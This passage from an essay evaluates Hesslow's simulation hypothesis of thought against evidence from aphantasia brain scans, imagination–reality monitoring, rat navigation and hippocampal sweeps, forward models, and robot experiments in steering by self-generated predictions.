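In 2025, Chang, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with brain scans in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*. They scanned a small group of people with aphantasia, confirmed by both the two-eyes test and the questionnaire, and a group with ordinary imagery. Participants were scanned while looking at coloured, striped patches and while trying to imagine them. The researchers could use activity in the primary visual cortex to tell what participants were trying to imagine, equally well in both groups.

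In cross-decoding, however, a program trained on what people saw could also identify what they imagined if they had ordinary imagery, but not if they had aphantasia. The left half of the visual cortex normally deals with things on our right, and the right half with things on our left, but in people with aphantasia the signal appeared on the same side as the thing they were trying to imagine. Chang and colleagues concluded that the visual cortex in aphantasia holds something related to imagery, but with less sensory information or with that information in a changed form.

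UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), the university's announcement of the study, went further and described the results as images that remain unconscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) objected in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that activity which doesn't resemble perception should not count as imagery, conscious or not. Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, argued that the activity in aphantasia either has different content from what people see or has the same content in a different format. In both cases, she argued, it is unclear how the activity could do what imagery is supposed to do, such as let people compare a remembered pattern with a new one. She added that a single study can't settle the matter. Mckilliam and Kirberg (2025), in *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, also found the evidence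 for unconscious imagery weaker than it first appears, partly because people may have conscious images that they fail to report.

The study's implications for Hesslow's theory depend on whether the activity counts as simulated perception. If it does, people with aphantasia may solve the ball puzzle by the mechanism he describes, so they are not the clear counterexample they seemed to be. But they would then be simulating a perception without experiencing anything, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that simulation inevitably brings an inner world with it. If the activity doesn't count, people with aphantasia neither simulate the perception nor experience it, which fits his claim, but they must be solving the puzzle in some other way.

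Hesslow's wording favours the stricter reading, since he requires activity "similar to that which occurs during perception". But failing to find such activity in the primary visual cortex does not rule it out elsewhere. If some people can visualise without this area, simulated perception might occur further along the visual pathway, where Wadia's team found such activity.

Phillips offers Hesslow a better reply. He thinks that people with aphantasia cannot picture how things look, such as their colour and detail, but that many can still imagine where things are and how they move. Brain injuries can destroy either ability and spare the other. Mental rotation and the ball puzzle depend mostly on layout, while the questionnaire measures vividness, so people could score very low on the questionnaire and still do well on both tasks. Some direct evidence comes from a patient known as MX, who had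 lost his visual imagery but showed the usual electrical sign of mental rotation over his parietal lobe when he turned letters in his mind. Hesslow includes the parietal cortex among the sensory areas, so he can count this as simulated perception.

The nurse might then plan her route without picturing the lifts, as long as she could simulate their position ahead of her and to the left. This stretches Hesslow's description, in which each view prompts the next turn. Monzel and colleagues report that many people with aphantasia say they are poor at finding their way, which would make sense if the look of a place normally helps. However, researchers have so far tested only parts of this skill.

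### Telling imagination from perception

The more alike imagining and perceiving are, the harder it is to explain why people seldom confuse them. The nurse who imagines the lifts does not reach out to press the button. But if her visual cortex is doing essentially what it does when she sees them, she, or at least her brain, must have some way to tell that they aren't there.

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why the brain would have this problem at all. A separate system for imagination would avoid the confusion, but it would have to duplicate everything the perceptual system has learned about how the world behaves. Copying only the image would not be enough. A camera can record where the players are in a video game, but it can't generate what happens next, because it doesn't contain the game. If the brain reuses the perceptual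 system, imagination can draw on all that learning, but the brain then has to keep imagination and perception apart. Hesslow is committed to reuse, so he has to accept this drawback.

People sometimes confuse what they imagine with what they see. In a classic experiment recounted in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, Cheves Perky showed people dim pictures of objects while they described those objects, and they took the pictures for their own imagination. People also make the opposite mistake. In *Mistaking imagination for reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) asked people to look for very faint stripes while imagining stripes. People were more likely to say they had seen the stripes when the ones they imagined matched the ones they were looking for.

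The brain may distinguish imagined images from real ones by recognising that it intended to produce them, or by their strength, since imagined signals are usually weaker than real ones. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) compared these explanations in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*. They tested each participant only once, so that nobody could learn from earlier trials that real stimuli might appear. They found that real and imagined signals mix, and that people judge something to be real when the combined signal is strong enough.

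Dijkstra and another group of colleagues looked for this process in the brain in a 2025 paper in *Neuron*. They found that activity in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain that is active in both seeing and imagining, varied from trial to trial, and that this variation predicted when people would confuse the two. According to the summary in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025), higher brain regions monitor signals in the fusiform gyrus to determine whether something is really there. In the *Neuron* study, the fusiform gyrus interacted with a network at the front of the brain whose activity reflected this yes-or-no judgement.

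The part about strength suits Hesslow's hypothesis because it fits James's remark that imagination is a milder degree of perception, and because it doesn't require anyone inside the head to inspect the images. A strong signal could have effects that a weak one lacks. But the simulated perception of the lifts must then be strong enough to make the nurse prepare to go down two floors and too weak to make her believe she has arrived. Hesslow's three assumptions do not explain how the brain keeps the signal within that range.

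Strength alone may not be enough to tell imagination from perception. Dijkstra and colleagues point out that some imagined scenes are rich in detail, and that images can come to mind unbidden, so a sense of having produced them is not a reliable sign either. They suggest that the brain weighs several such clues and adjusts to the situation, probably with help from the prefrontal cortex. This process would be compatible with simulation, but Hesslow would have to add it to his theory because it does more than link actions to the perceptions that follow them.

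### Thoughts without words or images

Endicott's observation that some thoughts seem to come without words or images is a problem for simulated perception as well as for covert speech. A woman on her way to work may wonder whether she locked the front door but, if asked a moment later, insist that she neither said anything to herself nor pictured the door. People with aphantasia may still imagine sounds or touches. Phillips has no visual imagery but says he has a perfectly good "mind's ear". But he also cites a survey in which about a quarter of people with aphantasia reported no imagery in any sense, and they evidently still think.

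Hesslow could reply that such people do simulate, but too weakly to notice. Reports of inner experience can be incomplete. When asked whether they ever had brief flashes of imagery, 30% of people with the lowest possible score on the imagery questionnaire said yes and nearly 10% were unsure. Phillips compares this to experiments on faint stimuli, in which cautious people may say they saw nothing when they did see something. Someone who expects a mental image to look like a photograph might also dismiss a faint impression of a door.

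Anyone could use this reply to explain away any report, so it needs support from evidence other than what people say. In aphantasia, that evidence is mixed. Chang and colleagues could identify what people were trying to imagine from their brain activity about as well in people with aphantasia as in people without it. This would be unexpected if people with aphantasia had ordinary images that were merely fainter. The two groups seemed to differ in the pattern of their brain activity.

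Researchers would have to record activity in the woman's sensory cortex at the moment she wondered about the front door, and check whether it resembled the activity of seeing a door or feeling a key turn. Even if it did, they would still not know whether the faint image was part of her wondering or only accompanied it.

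## Anticipation and the chaining of simulated steps

Hesslow's third assumption, anticipation, connects preparing actions without carrying them out to picturing things that aren't there. A person could do both without the two having much to do with each other. If getting ready to walk to the ward doors did not make the nurse picture the lifts, the nurse would have a covert action and perhaps an unrelated image, but would not have a route.

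The nurse has learned the connection by seeing the lifts every time she has made this walk. Hesslow thinks it would be "extremely wasteful" for an organism not to use such a regularity, which lets it react to a danger before its own behaviour causes the danger.

### Two functions

One can write the process as two functions. The response rule, B, takes what the brain currently perceives, s, and gives the response that it prepares, r:

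r = B(s)

The association, A, takes the perception and the prepared response together and gives the perception that usually follows, s′:

s′ = A(s, r)

The nurse starts with the view of the ward, s1. B takes s1 and produces r1, getting ready to walk to the doors. A takes s1 and r1 and produces s2, the view of the lifts. B then takes s2 and produces r2, getting ready to go down two floors, and A takes s2 and r2 and produces s3, the view of the basement corridor. The chain continues as each result of A goes back into B. When she really walks, B works in the same way, but the building supplies the next view.

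A needs both s1 and r1 as inputs because the same action has different results in different situations. Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, gives the example of imagining that you twist a letter "b" or a letter "d". The hand movement is the same, but the resulting image is different. The shorter notation r1 → s2 omits s1, though Hesslow does say that r1 evokes s2 when it occurs in the presence of s1.

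### The rat that avoided the dark box

In 1949 Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman let a rat explore a T-shaped maze with a dark box at the end of the left arm and a light box at the end of the right. Both boxes contained food. They then put the rat in a separate chamber similar to the dark box and gave it electric shocks through the feet. Back in the maze, it went to the light box without entering the left arm.

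This was awkward for psychologists who followed Edward Thorndike's law of effect, according to which animals repeat rewarded responses and drop unrewarded ones. Left turns had led to food just as right turns had, and nobody had punished the rat for turning left. The rat seemed to have worked out that it would find something unpleasant on the left.

Hesslow has a simpler explanation, which the two functions make easy to follow. Let c be what the rat perceives at the junction:

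1. B(c) = begin to turn left. The rat prepares the turn but has not yet made it.
2. A(c, turn left) = the dark box. The rat learned this link while exploring.
3. B(dark box) = fear. The rat learned this response in the separate chamber, and the fear stops the turn.

The shocks changed only the rat's response to dark boxes, not its knowledge of where left turns lead. The new response and this knowledge together produced behaviour that neither kind of training had taught.

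It is less clear why the rat then turns right. The rat is still at the junction and still perceives c, so if B never changed, it would begin to turn left again, become afraid again, and stay there. In his slides, Hesslow says that a stimulus prepares many responses at once and that one of them "wins". Fear could therefore weaken the left turn until the right turn wins. B would then give several responses instead of one, and the simulation itself could alter their strengths.

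Hesslow explains devaluation experiments in the same way. Rats learn to press a lever for one reward and to pull a chain for another. Then, away from the lever and chain, the experimenters repeatedly pair one reward with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats can choose again, they avoid the response that used to bring that reward, although the response itself never made them ill. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues took such results as evidence that rats have beliefs about causes and represent their goals. Hesslow thinks a rat merely starts to press the lever, anticipates a reward that now disgusts it, and stops.

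These explanations overlap, because a rat with association A has stored the fact that the lever brings this particular reward, which is a large part of what anyone would mean by a belief about causes. Both experiments show that rats take account of what their actions lead to, but not that the rat's sensory cortex was active as it would be when seeing the dark box or tasting the reward. Explaining either result also requires only one simulated step, so the experiments provide little evidence about chains.

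### Maps and routes

Tolman thought that rats form a cognitive map, an internal representation of where places are in relation to each other. A rat with such a map could find the dark box on it, recall that dark boxes are dangerous, and choose the other arm without starting to turn left.

Hesslow replies that a set of associations can serve the same purpose as a map. He cites Ronald Chrisley, who showed in 1990 how a robot could learn what it would sense after each movement. If the robot has learned that one movement leads from a to b and another from b to c, it can predict that the two together lead from a to c. It will then behave as if it had looked up the route on a map, although it has no overview of the area.

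The T-maze experiment cannot distinguish between these accounts, because the rat had already walked down both arms. A better test would open a shortcut across ground the rat has never covered, where it could work out the direction from a map but would have no associations to draw on. Researchers could also record the shocked rat's brain activity at the junction. If Hesslow is right, they should find preparation for a left turn, then activity like that produced by seeing the dark box, then fear, and only then the turn to the right.

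Nobody has recorded that whole sequence, but researchers have recorded something like its middle part in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Each of its place cells fires when the rat is in a certain spot, so the active cells show the rat's location. But several times a second, the activity sweeps ahead through cells for places the rat has not yet reached. In *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) credit Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) with first reporting sweeps that may reflect planning. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that the activity alternated between two upcoming paths, with one path in each cycle and eight cycles a second.

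The sweeps that Kay's team recorded did not predict which way the rat would go, and later work has made it more doubtful that the rat was simulating a left turn, then a right turn, then a left turn again. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded from 16 rats and found that sweeps alternated between left and right even on an open floor with no fork. The sweeps continued during dreaming sleep. Nakano and colleagues then analysed recordings from one rat in an M-shaped maze and found the same alternation at a corner where the rat could go only one way. At the main junction, activity in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, led the alternation by about 35 milliseconds. The sweeps at a fork may therefore be part of a general habit of scanning to both sides, whether or not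 the animal has a decision to make.

Vollan and colleagues also found sweeps that extended into places the rat had never visited and could not reach. This is a problem for Hesslow in particular, since a rat cannot have learned by repetition what it would perceive after a walk it has never taken.

The best recent evidence for a map comes from a maze of raised platforms, where rats must approach a hidden goal indirectly and often face away from it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed more than 137,000 sweeps from five rats. The sweeps tended to point towards the remembered goal, whichever way the rat was moving or facing, and did so more strongly before correct choices than before mistakes. Their direction was unrelated to the rat's movements just before or just after. If prepared steps evoked the sweeps, one would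 expect their direction to be at least somewhat related to the rat's next steps. Hesslow could answer that "going to the goal" is itself a general covert action, which evokes the goal directly. He would still have to explain why the sweep passes through the places in between, including places to which the rat has no direct path.

In other recordings, the activity looks more like a stored route. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* reports on six rats that ran four routes from the same start box. While a rat was still in the box or on the shared first stretch, its place cells fired in a pattern that depended on the route it was about to take. Two routes that ended at the same goal had different patterns, as one would expect if the rats remembered sequences of steps.

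Hesslow accepts that people may sometimes form and use cognitive maps, and claims only that something simpler can often be enough. These findings are consistent with that claim, but they make it much harder to defend his suggestion that we might not need cognitive maps at all, at least for rats. The hippocampus also has no obvious place in his scheme, which puts r in the frontal lobes and s in the sensory cortex, even though he cites evidence that people with hippocampal damage struggle to imagine new experiences.

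### Longer chains

Hesslow uses the Tower of London, a ball puzzle that requires several steps, as an example of simulation. The puzzle has three pouches, which hold one, two and three balls, and the player moves one ball at a time to match a given pattern in as few moves as possible. Brain scans of people solving the puzzle show activity in premotor areas and in the parietal and occipital cortex, as his account requires. The basal ganglia are also active, and people with Parkinson's disease, which affects these structures, perform differently or worse. Hesslow expects this because covert movements should depend on the basal ganglia in the same way as overt ones.

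However, a scan that covers the whole task cannot show that each prepared move caused the next imagined arrangement. Unlike the T-maze, the puzzle also requires a player to go back if she finds, after three moves for example, that she has reached a dead end. She can imagine reversing the last move, or look at the real balls and start again, and either would count as a simulated chain. But she also needs some way to recognize that going back is now the right response.

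Hesslow also drew a diagram that builds up to inner conversation in three stages. In the first, someone hears a question. The sound activates the auditory cortex and then Wernicke's area, which is involved in understanding speech. Broca's area forms a reply, and the motor cortex sends it to the mouth. In the second, the person hears her own reply and responds to it using the same areas, so she is talking to herself aloud. In the third, the prepared reply passes directly from Broca's area to the auditory cortex or Wernicke's area, so she hears what she was going to say without saying it and can respond silently.

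The new connection in the third stage is again A, applied to words instead of corridors. It should be easy to learn, because saying a word is almost always followed by hearing it. Rehearsing a conversation with someone else is harder, because A must supply the other person's answers, which are much less predictable than the sound of one's own voice. Hesslow points out that people can answer a question and become conscious of having done so only a few hundred milliseconds later. He suggests that a series of unconscious steps could add up to an inner conversation.

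### Starting, branching and stopping

Hesslow denies that any part of the nurse's brain runs the simulation or inspects the result. He thinks anticipation goes on all the time, so that even when the nurse is really walking, she anticipates what comes a few steps ahead. Whatever would prompt her to set off can also prompt her to simulate setting off. No part of her brain has to judge the simulation, because a simulated perception evokes the feelings she has learned to associate with the real one. In the same way, when the rat anticipates the dark box, its fear stops it from turning left.

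Hesslow illustrates his objection to homunculus theories with patients who cannot name an object but can still act on it appropriately. If seeing a tree meant presenting it to an inner viewer, it would be odd for the viewer to know where to point but not what to say. The condition is easier to explain if a sight is connected separately to many responses, because an injury can then break one connection and leave the others.

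The two functions show how much this leaves to be explained. If A and B are fixed, the starting point determines everything that follows:

next s = A(s, B(s))

The nurse would imagine the route to X-ray every time she stood at the desk, even when she wanted lunch. If the chain brought her back to a view she had already imagined, she would repeat the same steps until something interrupted her.

B therefore needs a further input, m, for what the nurse wants, so the rule becomes r = B(s, m). Hesslow's account allows for this, because he says that the frontal lobes respond to motivational structures as well as to the senses. But he leaves m out of his notation, which is why Cotterill could complain that the animal's own drive was missing. Adding m explains how the chain starts. When a call from X-ray changes what the nurse wants, the same view of the ward prompts a different covert action.

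Hesslow can explain branching with his idea that a stimulus prepares many responses. In an example from his slides, a person sees a ball and prepares to kick it, catch it, grab it and point at it. Hesslow holds that even the responses that are not selected evoke simulated perceptions, so the person can later report having thought about kicking the ball. The nurse could likewise imagine both the lifts and the stairs. But with two options at each of ten steps there are 1,024 routes, and she would need some way to ignore nearly all of them and to keep one in mind while she tries another.

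Stopping is even harder, because the nurse has to stop when the plan succeeds. If the imagined sign of the X-ray department had only its usual effect, she would prepare to go in and then imagine the visit. Instead, she has to stop imagining and set off from the desk.

Engineers who build chains of simulated steps have had to add something beyond prediction and movement selection. *Detecting Affordances by Visuomotor Simulation* (Schenck, Hasenbein and Möller, 2016) describes a robot with one component that predicts what it will sense and another that picks its next movement, each feeding the other. The paper adopts an earlier analysis on which such a system also needs goals and a way to evaluate predicted states. The robot treats a predicted collision as bad. It runs many simulations from the same starting point, and a separate rule classifies a group of obstacles as passable if any run gets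 through. This rule is an addition to the two components, though it is not a little person in the head.

### How errors build up

A longer chain is also less reliable, because each simulated perception is the starting point for the next. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. At p = 0.95, that chance is about 60% for ten steps and about 0.6% for a hundred. To have an even chance of getting a hundred steps right, the nurse would need to be right 99.3% of the time on each one.

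The nurse does not have this problem on a real walk, because the next view corrects any mistake in what she expected, whereas an imagined walk provides no such correction. Grush describes an experiment by Daniel Wolpert and colleagues that seems to show both the build-up of error and its correction. People moved an unseen hand and then judged where it was. They overestimated how far it had gone, and the error grew with movements lasting up to about one second and shrank with longer ones. Wolpert's team concluded that the brain first estimates the hand's position by predicting from its own commands, which lets errors compound, and that the estimate improves once sensations from the arm arrive.

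Machines can do better than 95% per step if the task is simple. When Schenck and colleagues had their robot predict fifty movements ahead, it misplaced obstacles sideways by an average of 35.5 pixels in a panorama 1,571 pixels wide, or about 2%. But it had only three movements to choose from, and the researchers tested it on the same runs that supplied its training data. In long simulations, distant obstacles grew larger as they moved away from the robot, so the researchers had to add a correction.

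Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. If the nurse imagines taking the wrong corridor, her later steps will be wrong for this journey, however well she knows the building. But some errors do no harm. If she imagines the lift doors in the wrong colour, she will still prepare to go down two floors, because B gives the same response to many slightly different views.

General actions help more because a plan made of them needs fewer steps. If each step is 95% reliable, a five-step plan is right about 77% of the time, while a plan of a hundred footsteps is almost never right. This gives Hesslow a good reason to want covert actions like "going to Paris". But a general step leaves out details, such as a locked door, that the nurse might have simulated the walk to discover.

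### Associations or a model

A is by definition a forward model. Yet Hesslow presents his theory as doing without internal models, while Grush thinks imagery is impossible without them.

Grush calls a forward model an emulator. During a real movement, the emulator uses the efference copy to predict the resulting sensations. To produce imagery, the brain holds back the command, disregards the senses, and runs the emulator alone. Grush contrasts this with Jeannerod's view that imagining a movement consists only of activity in the motor system. On that view, he argues, a pilot could get instrument readings by moving her hands and feet in an empty room. She needs an aircraft or a flight simulator to turn those movements into readings, just as the brain needs a body or an emulator to turn motor plans into sensations.

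This is a good argument against the view that covert action is enough for imagery, but Hesslow does not hold that view. His third assumption adds a mechanism by which covert actions evoke their expected sensory results. Grush says that an emulator could be a large associative memory that stores past commands with their results and looks up the closest match, and Hesslow's associations fit that description.

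Hesslow more or less accepted this in 2012, when he allowed that his associations could explain how the brain builds an internal model. But he compared appeals to such models to "dormitive virtues", the mock explanation that opium makes people sleepy because it has a power to cause sleep. He is right that saying the nurse anticipates the lifts because she has a model of the hospital explains nothing unless one also says how the model works, but the same applies to saying that she has an association.

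They differ more over what A has to contain. Grush prefers an emulator whose parts correspond to features of the real thing, such as the angle of the elbow and the inertia of the arm, and affect one another as those features do. Such an emulator could predict the result of a combination the person has never met, while a record of past results could offer only the nearest match. Hesslow says he can imagine flying an aeroplane, although he has never flown one, because he has pulled levers, sat in front of instrument panels and looked out of aircraft windows. That seems right, but simple associations do not explain how these pieces come together in a sensible order.

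A related problem arises if two floors of the hospital have identical corridors. If s is only the current view, A(s, r) must give the same result on both floors, and the nurse will sometimes imagine coming out in the wrong department. To avoid this, her brain must also keep track of which floor she is on. Grush allows for an emulator of the body and its surroundings as well as one of the sensory input. The former would solve the problem, but it would also be much like the map that Hesslow hoped to avoid.

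The two positions in the dispute over location are partly compatible. Grush describes Murphy, a robot arm designed by Bartlett Mel in the 1980s, which has a camera connected to a grid of 64 by 64 units. The units learn which image follows each movement. Murphy can then disconnect the camera and use the same grid to simulate movements until it finds a way round the obstacles. Its forward model is therefore in the same units that process the camera's images, which is where Hesslow says simulation takes place.

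Researchers in the forward-model tradition often place the emulator for bodily movement in the cerebellum, which is active when people imagine moving. Hesslow attributes this activity to the cerebellum's ordinary job of timing and coordinating movements, which covert movements also need. Brain scans alone cannot settle this disagreement. It would help to find people with cerebellar damage who could no longer predict the results of their actions but whose perception and ability to start an action were intact.

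Evolution also does not clearly support Hesslow's position, though he supposes it does. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018) point out in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* that even insects have simple forward models.

### Evidence that actions evoke perceptions

Hesslow admits that anticipation has the weakest direct support of the three assumptions, but he sees plenty of indirect evidence for it. Nerve fibres that could support anticipation run from the frontal lobes to all parts of the sensory cortex, but their function is poorly understood. In monkeys, movement affects the activity of some neurons in an area that combines information from several senses.

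Some experiments suggest that covert actions shape what people imagine. In 1998 Mark Wexler and colleagues had people rotate shapes in their minds while twisting a handle. Grush reports that they did much better when the shape and the handle turned in the same direction. In another study, people predicted how far a glass of water could tilt before it spilled, and were more accurate when they imagined tilting it themselves. Both results fit the idea that preparing a movement helps to produce the next image, but the movement could also be helping an image that has some other source.

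The evidence from eye movements is open to the same doubt. When people recall a scene in front of a blank screen, their eyes tend to move as if they were looking from one object to the next. Hesslow takes this to mean that behaviour drives the imagery, but the image might equally come first and guide the eyes.

Paralysed and missing limbs provide stronger evidence. Some people who are paralysed on one side after brain damage are unaware of it, and when they try to move the arm they apparently feel it move. Hesslow could explain this by saying that preparing the movement evoked its usual sensation. People who have lost a limb often still feel it as a phantom, and Grush reports that those who cannot move the phantom were commonly paralysed in that limb before the amputation. Those who lost the limb suddenly can usually move the phantom. We would expect this if A is learned, because the brains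 of people who were paralysed first had time to learn that trying to move the limb produced no feeling of movement. However, Grush heard about this pattern in conversation with the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, and says that it has exceptions.

The brain responds more weakly to sensations that we cause ourselves. This seems to count against the hypothesis, since it could mean that preparing an action suppresses activity in the sensory cortex. Hesslow replies that the weaker response comes after the movement is complete, so a simulated perception could still occur beforehand.

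That reply does not cover Whitford's later experiment with inner syllables, in which the response to a matching sound was weaker although nobody had spoken. The result suggests that a covert action can affect the auditory cortex differently depending on the syllable, which is part of what anticipation requires. But a weaker response to a real sound is not the same as hearing a sound that isn't there. To show that a covert action evokes a simulated perception, researchers would have to record from the motor and auditory areas together, in silence, and find that motor activity for "ba" regularly came just before auditory activity for "ba".

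## Robots that steer by their own predictions

Nobody has yet recorded a whole simulated chain in a brain, but researchers can build one in a robot and observe the result. The robot needs a response rule, B, that turns sensor readings into wheel movements, and an association, A, that predicts the next readings. The researchers then disconnect the sensors and feed in the predictions instead, so the robot moves blind, using only A and B.

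Hesslow worked on two early experiments of this kind with Dan-Anders Jirenhed and Tom Ziemke of the University of Skövde in Sweden. A study of people inspired the experiments. In 1982 Lee and Thompson described how people who had looked around a room and then closed their eyes could walk to marks on the floor, avoid obstacles and throw things at targets almost as well as with their eyes open. If people do this by simulating what they would see, a robot with good enough predictions should be able to do something similar.

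### The 2001 experiment

In *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001) used a computer simulation of the Khepera, a round robot about 55 millimetres across with a motor for each of its two wheels. Its eight infrared sensors could detect a wall only within about the robot's own width. The robot had to drive around inside two small walled environments without hitting anything.

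A small recurrent network controlled the robot. Such a network carries some of its earlier activity over to the next step, which gives it a short memory. This one had eight inputs for the sensors, two outputs for the motors, three hidden units in between, and three context units that stored the hidden units' previous values. The researchers evolved the connections rather than setting them by hand. They tested 150 networks, made slightly altered copies of the best 30, and repeated this for 500 generations.

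At first the networks only had to drive fast and straight without collisions, which they learned in under 100 generations. The researchers then evolved networks with eight more outputs, which had to predict each sensor's reading at the next step. In every generation they picked the 60 best drivers, and from these the 30 best predictors.

Finally, they took the 20 best predictors from each environment and tested them without further training. Each robot drove with its sensors on for 200 or 250 steps, then alternated between ten steps on its own predictions and 40 steps with its sensors on, for a total of five blind phases. The wheels kept turning throughout, so the researchers could see where the robot went when it steered by its predictions.

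The robots didn't get far by steering with their predictions. The two that the study describes in detail hit a wall only once between them, but ten steps is a short distance, and they usually failed to start a turn when they needed to. One missed two turns, went the wrong way in another phase, and correctly continued a turn it had already started.

The front sensors were the main problem, because their range was so short that their readings changed only when the robot was about to run into something. Suppose that a front sensor's reading changes in 5 steps out of 100. A network that always predicts "the same as now" will be right in the other 95, so evolution can improve its accuracy only slightly. But the five steps it gets wrong are the ones in which the robot has to turn. The error also sustains itself in a blind phase, because the network's input is then its own prediction that nothing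 is ahead, which leads it to predict the same again.

Jirenhed and colleagues concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against Hesslow's hypothesis. This seems right, since a failure might only mean that the network was too small or the sensors too weak, and they suspected both. They also pointed out that Lee and Thompson's participants had seen the whole room before closing their eyes, while the robot had never sensed more than the next few centimetres.

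### The 2005 experiment

For the next experiment, the team changed the sensors, the environment, the network and how they selected the predictions. In *Internal simulation of perception*, Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005) presented the experiment as a way to explore whether a robot could have an "inner world".

The new robot was again a simulated Khepera, but it had a long-range "rod sensor" that covered about 30 degrees and reached about 30 centimetres. Its environment was a square circuit of four equally long corridors, with an upright rod beyond the end of each. The walls were too low for the sensor to detect, so the robot had to steer by the rods to avoid the walls. As it approached a rod, the readings changed gradually over many steps, which gave the network much more to predict than the abrupt signals of the old sensors.

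The robot now had two separate networks. The acting network took ten sensor values and produced the two wheel speeds through five hidden units. The predicting network took the sensor values and the wheel speeds and produced the next ten sensor values, so it had the form of a forward model. Neither network was recurrent. The team had also tried recurrent networks, but these did worse.

The researchers evolved the acting network first, with the sensors on. At every step, it earned a score of

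f = v_l + v_r − |v_l − v_r|

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels. A speed of 1 means full speed forwards, 0.5 means standing still and 0 means full speed backwards. A robot driving straight ahead at full speed scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If it slows its right wheel to 0.6 in order to turn right, it scores 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. The formula always gives twice the speed of the slower wheel, so every turn costs points. A crash cost more, because it ended the run and with it the chance to score. The best strategy was therefore to drive fast and turn only as much as the corridors required.

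The researchers then evolved the predicting network. Their most important change was to stop rewarding accurate predictions. Instead, they disconnected the sensors, let the acting network drive using the predictions, and scored the driving with the same formula. A prediction could be very inaccurate without lowering the score, as long as it made the robot turn at the right moment. Always predicting "no change" no longer earned a good score, because the robot would crash at the first corner.

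In the best-known run, the robot first drove one round of the circuit with the sensor on, then a second without it. The blind round took more than 100 steps and included four well-timed turns. The robot hit nothing, and the paths of the two rounds are hard to tell apart on the plot. Some blind runs lasted hundreds of steps.

Many other runs ended in a collision. In one, the robot made its first turn too early and would have hit a wall. When the researchers removed the walls and repeated the run, the robot traced the shape of the circuit quite accurately, but at the wrong angle. Its predictions had captured the shape of the route but could not correct a mistake about its position. A person walking with closed eyes could correct her course after brushing against a wall, but the way the runs were scored did not allow the robot to do the same.

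The method also worked for only one style of driving. Some acting networks steered the robot straight at the rod and then turned it sharply, and the team never found a predicting network that could keep such a robot on course. They also failed when they evolved the two networks together, although they had expected this to make the driving easier to predict.

### Why the predictions looked wrong

The researchers expected the robot's predictions to look like the readings it would have received from the rods, but the predictions did not look like those readings in this run or any other the team examined.

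The robot followed nearly the same path in both rounds, but its acting network also controlled the turns differently. When the sensor was on, one hidden unit, h2, mostly controlled them. The sight of a rod kept h2 active, and h2 kept the right wheel moving. At the end of a corridor the robot had already begun to veer, so it lost sight of the rod. The activity of h2 then dropped, the right wheel slowed, and the robot turned right for five steps. In the blind round, h2 stayed fully active throughout and had no part in the turns. Two other units, h1 and h3, slowed the right wheel instead, and the turn took four steps.

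Ziemke and colleagues traced the mismatch to the lack of memory. In the middle of a turn, the robot can detect no rod, so for several steps the real readings stay the same. Then the next rod comes into view. In simplified form, the readings are:

rod → nothing → nothing → nothing → nothing → next rod

A network without memory always gives the same output for the same input. If it predicts "nothing" after "nothing", it will never predict the next rod, and if it predicts "next rod", it will do so several steps too soon. The wheel speeds don't help, because they depend on the same readings. The nurse had the same problem with identical corridors on two floors.

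So this robot could not have produced accurate predictions and also turned correctly. It had to make each "nothing" slightly different from the one before, so that it could respond differently to the fourth than to the first. Evolution achieved this with several self-generated inputs that changed steadily during the blind round, where the real ones would have jumped or stayed still. These inputs were supposed to stand in for the view of a rod, but they also recorded how many steps the robot had taken.

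### Was it simulated perception?

Ziemke and colleagues raise this question and leave it open. Their robot clearly did part of what Hesslow describes. Each self-generated input entered the acting network in the same place as a real sensor reading and prompted a movement, which helped produce the next input. The acting network had evolved only on real readings and did not change afterwards, so the predictions had to work through responses the robot already had. These inputs count as simulated perceptions if the term covers anything that does the job of a real perception.

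One can also look for the resemblance in the network's hidden units. Lee and Thompson's participants had their eyes closed, so any simulated view of the room must have arisen in their brains and not at their eyes. The robot's equivalent of a perception might then be the activity of its hidden units. Ziemke and colleagues found that the blind patterns of h1 and h3 roughly approximated the sighted ones. But they also recognized that hidden units that have to produce similar movements are likely to show similar activity anyway, which weakens the argument.

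Other researchers have found the same kind of mismatch and did not consider it a problem. Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi (2011), in *Evolution of a predictive internal model in an embodied and situated agent*, evolved simulated robots that had to keep up a rhythmic behaviour when their sensors temporarily stopped working. The best robots anticipated what their next sensory state would mean for their behaviour, but not the exact readings. The researchers concluded that self-generated states need not match sensory states in detail and may contain more abstract information that is closer to what the robot has to do.

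Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, got a similar result with a more modern method. Their agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it there. It received real observations only at random steps. At the other steps it received the output of its own world model, a learned network that predicts how the environment will change. As in the 2005 experiment, the researchers never rewarded accurate prediction. They trained the world model together with the policy, which chooses the actions, and rewarded only success at the task. The agent could still do the task when it saw one observation in ten, and about half the time when it saw one in twenty.

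Freeman and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside one of these world models. There, the pole came to rest at a slant, which a real pole would not do. Yet the new policy could swing up the pole in the original environment and balance it briefly. The world model had learned what the agent needed for the swing, the hard part of the task, but little about balancing, for which an occasional real observation was enough.

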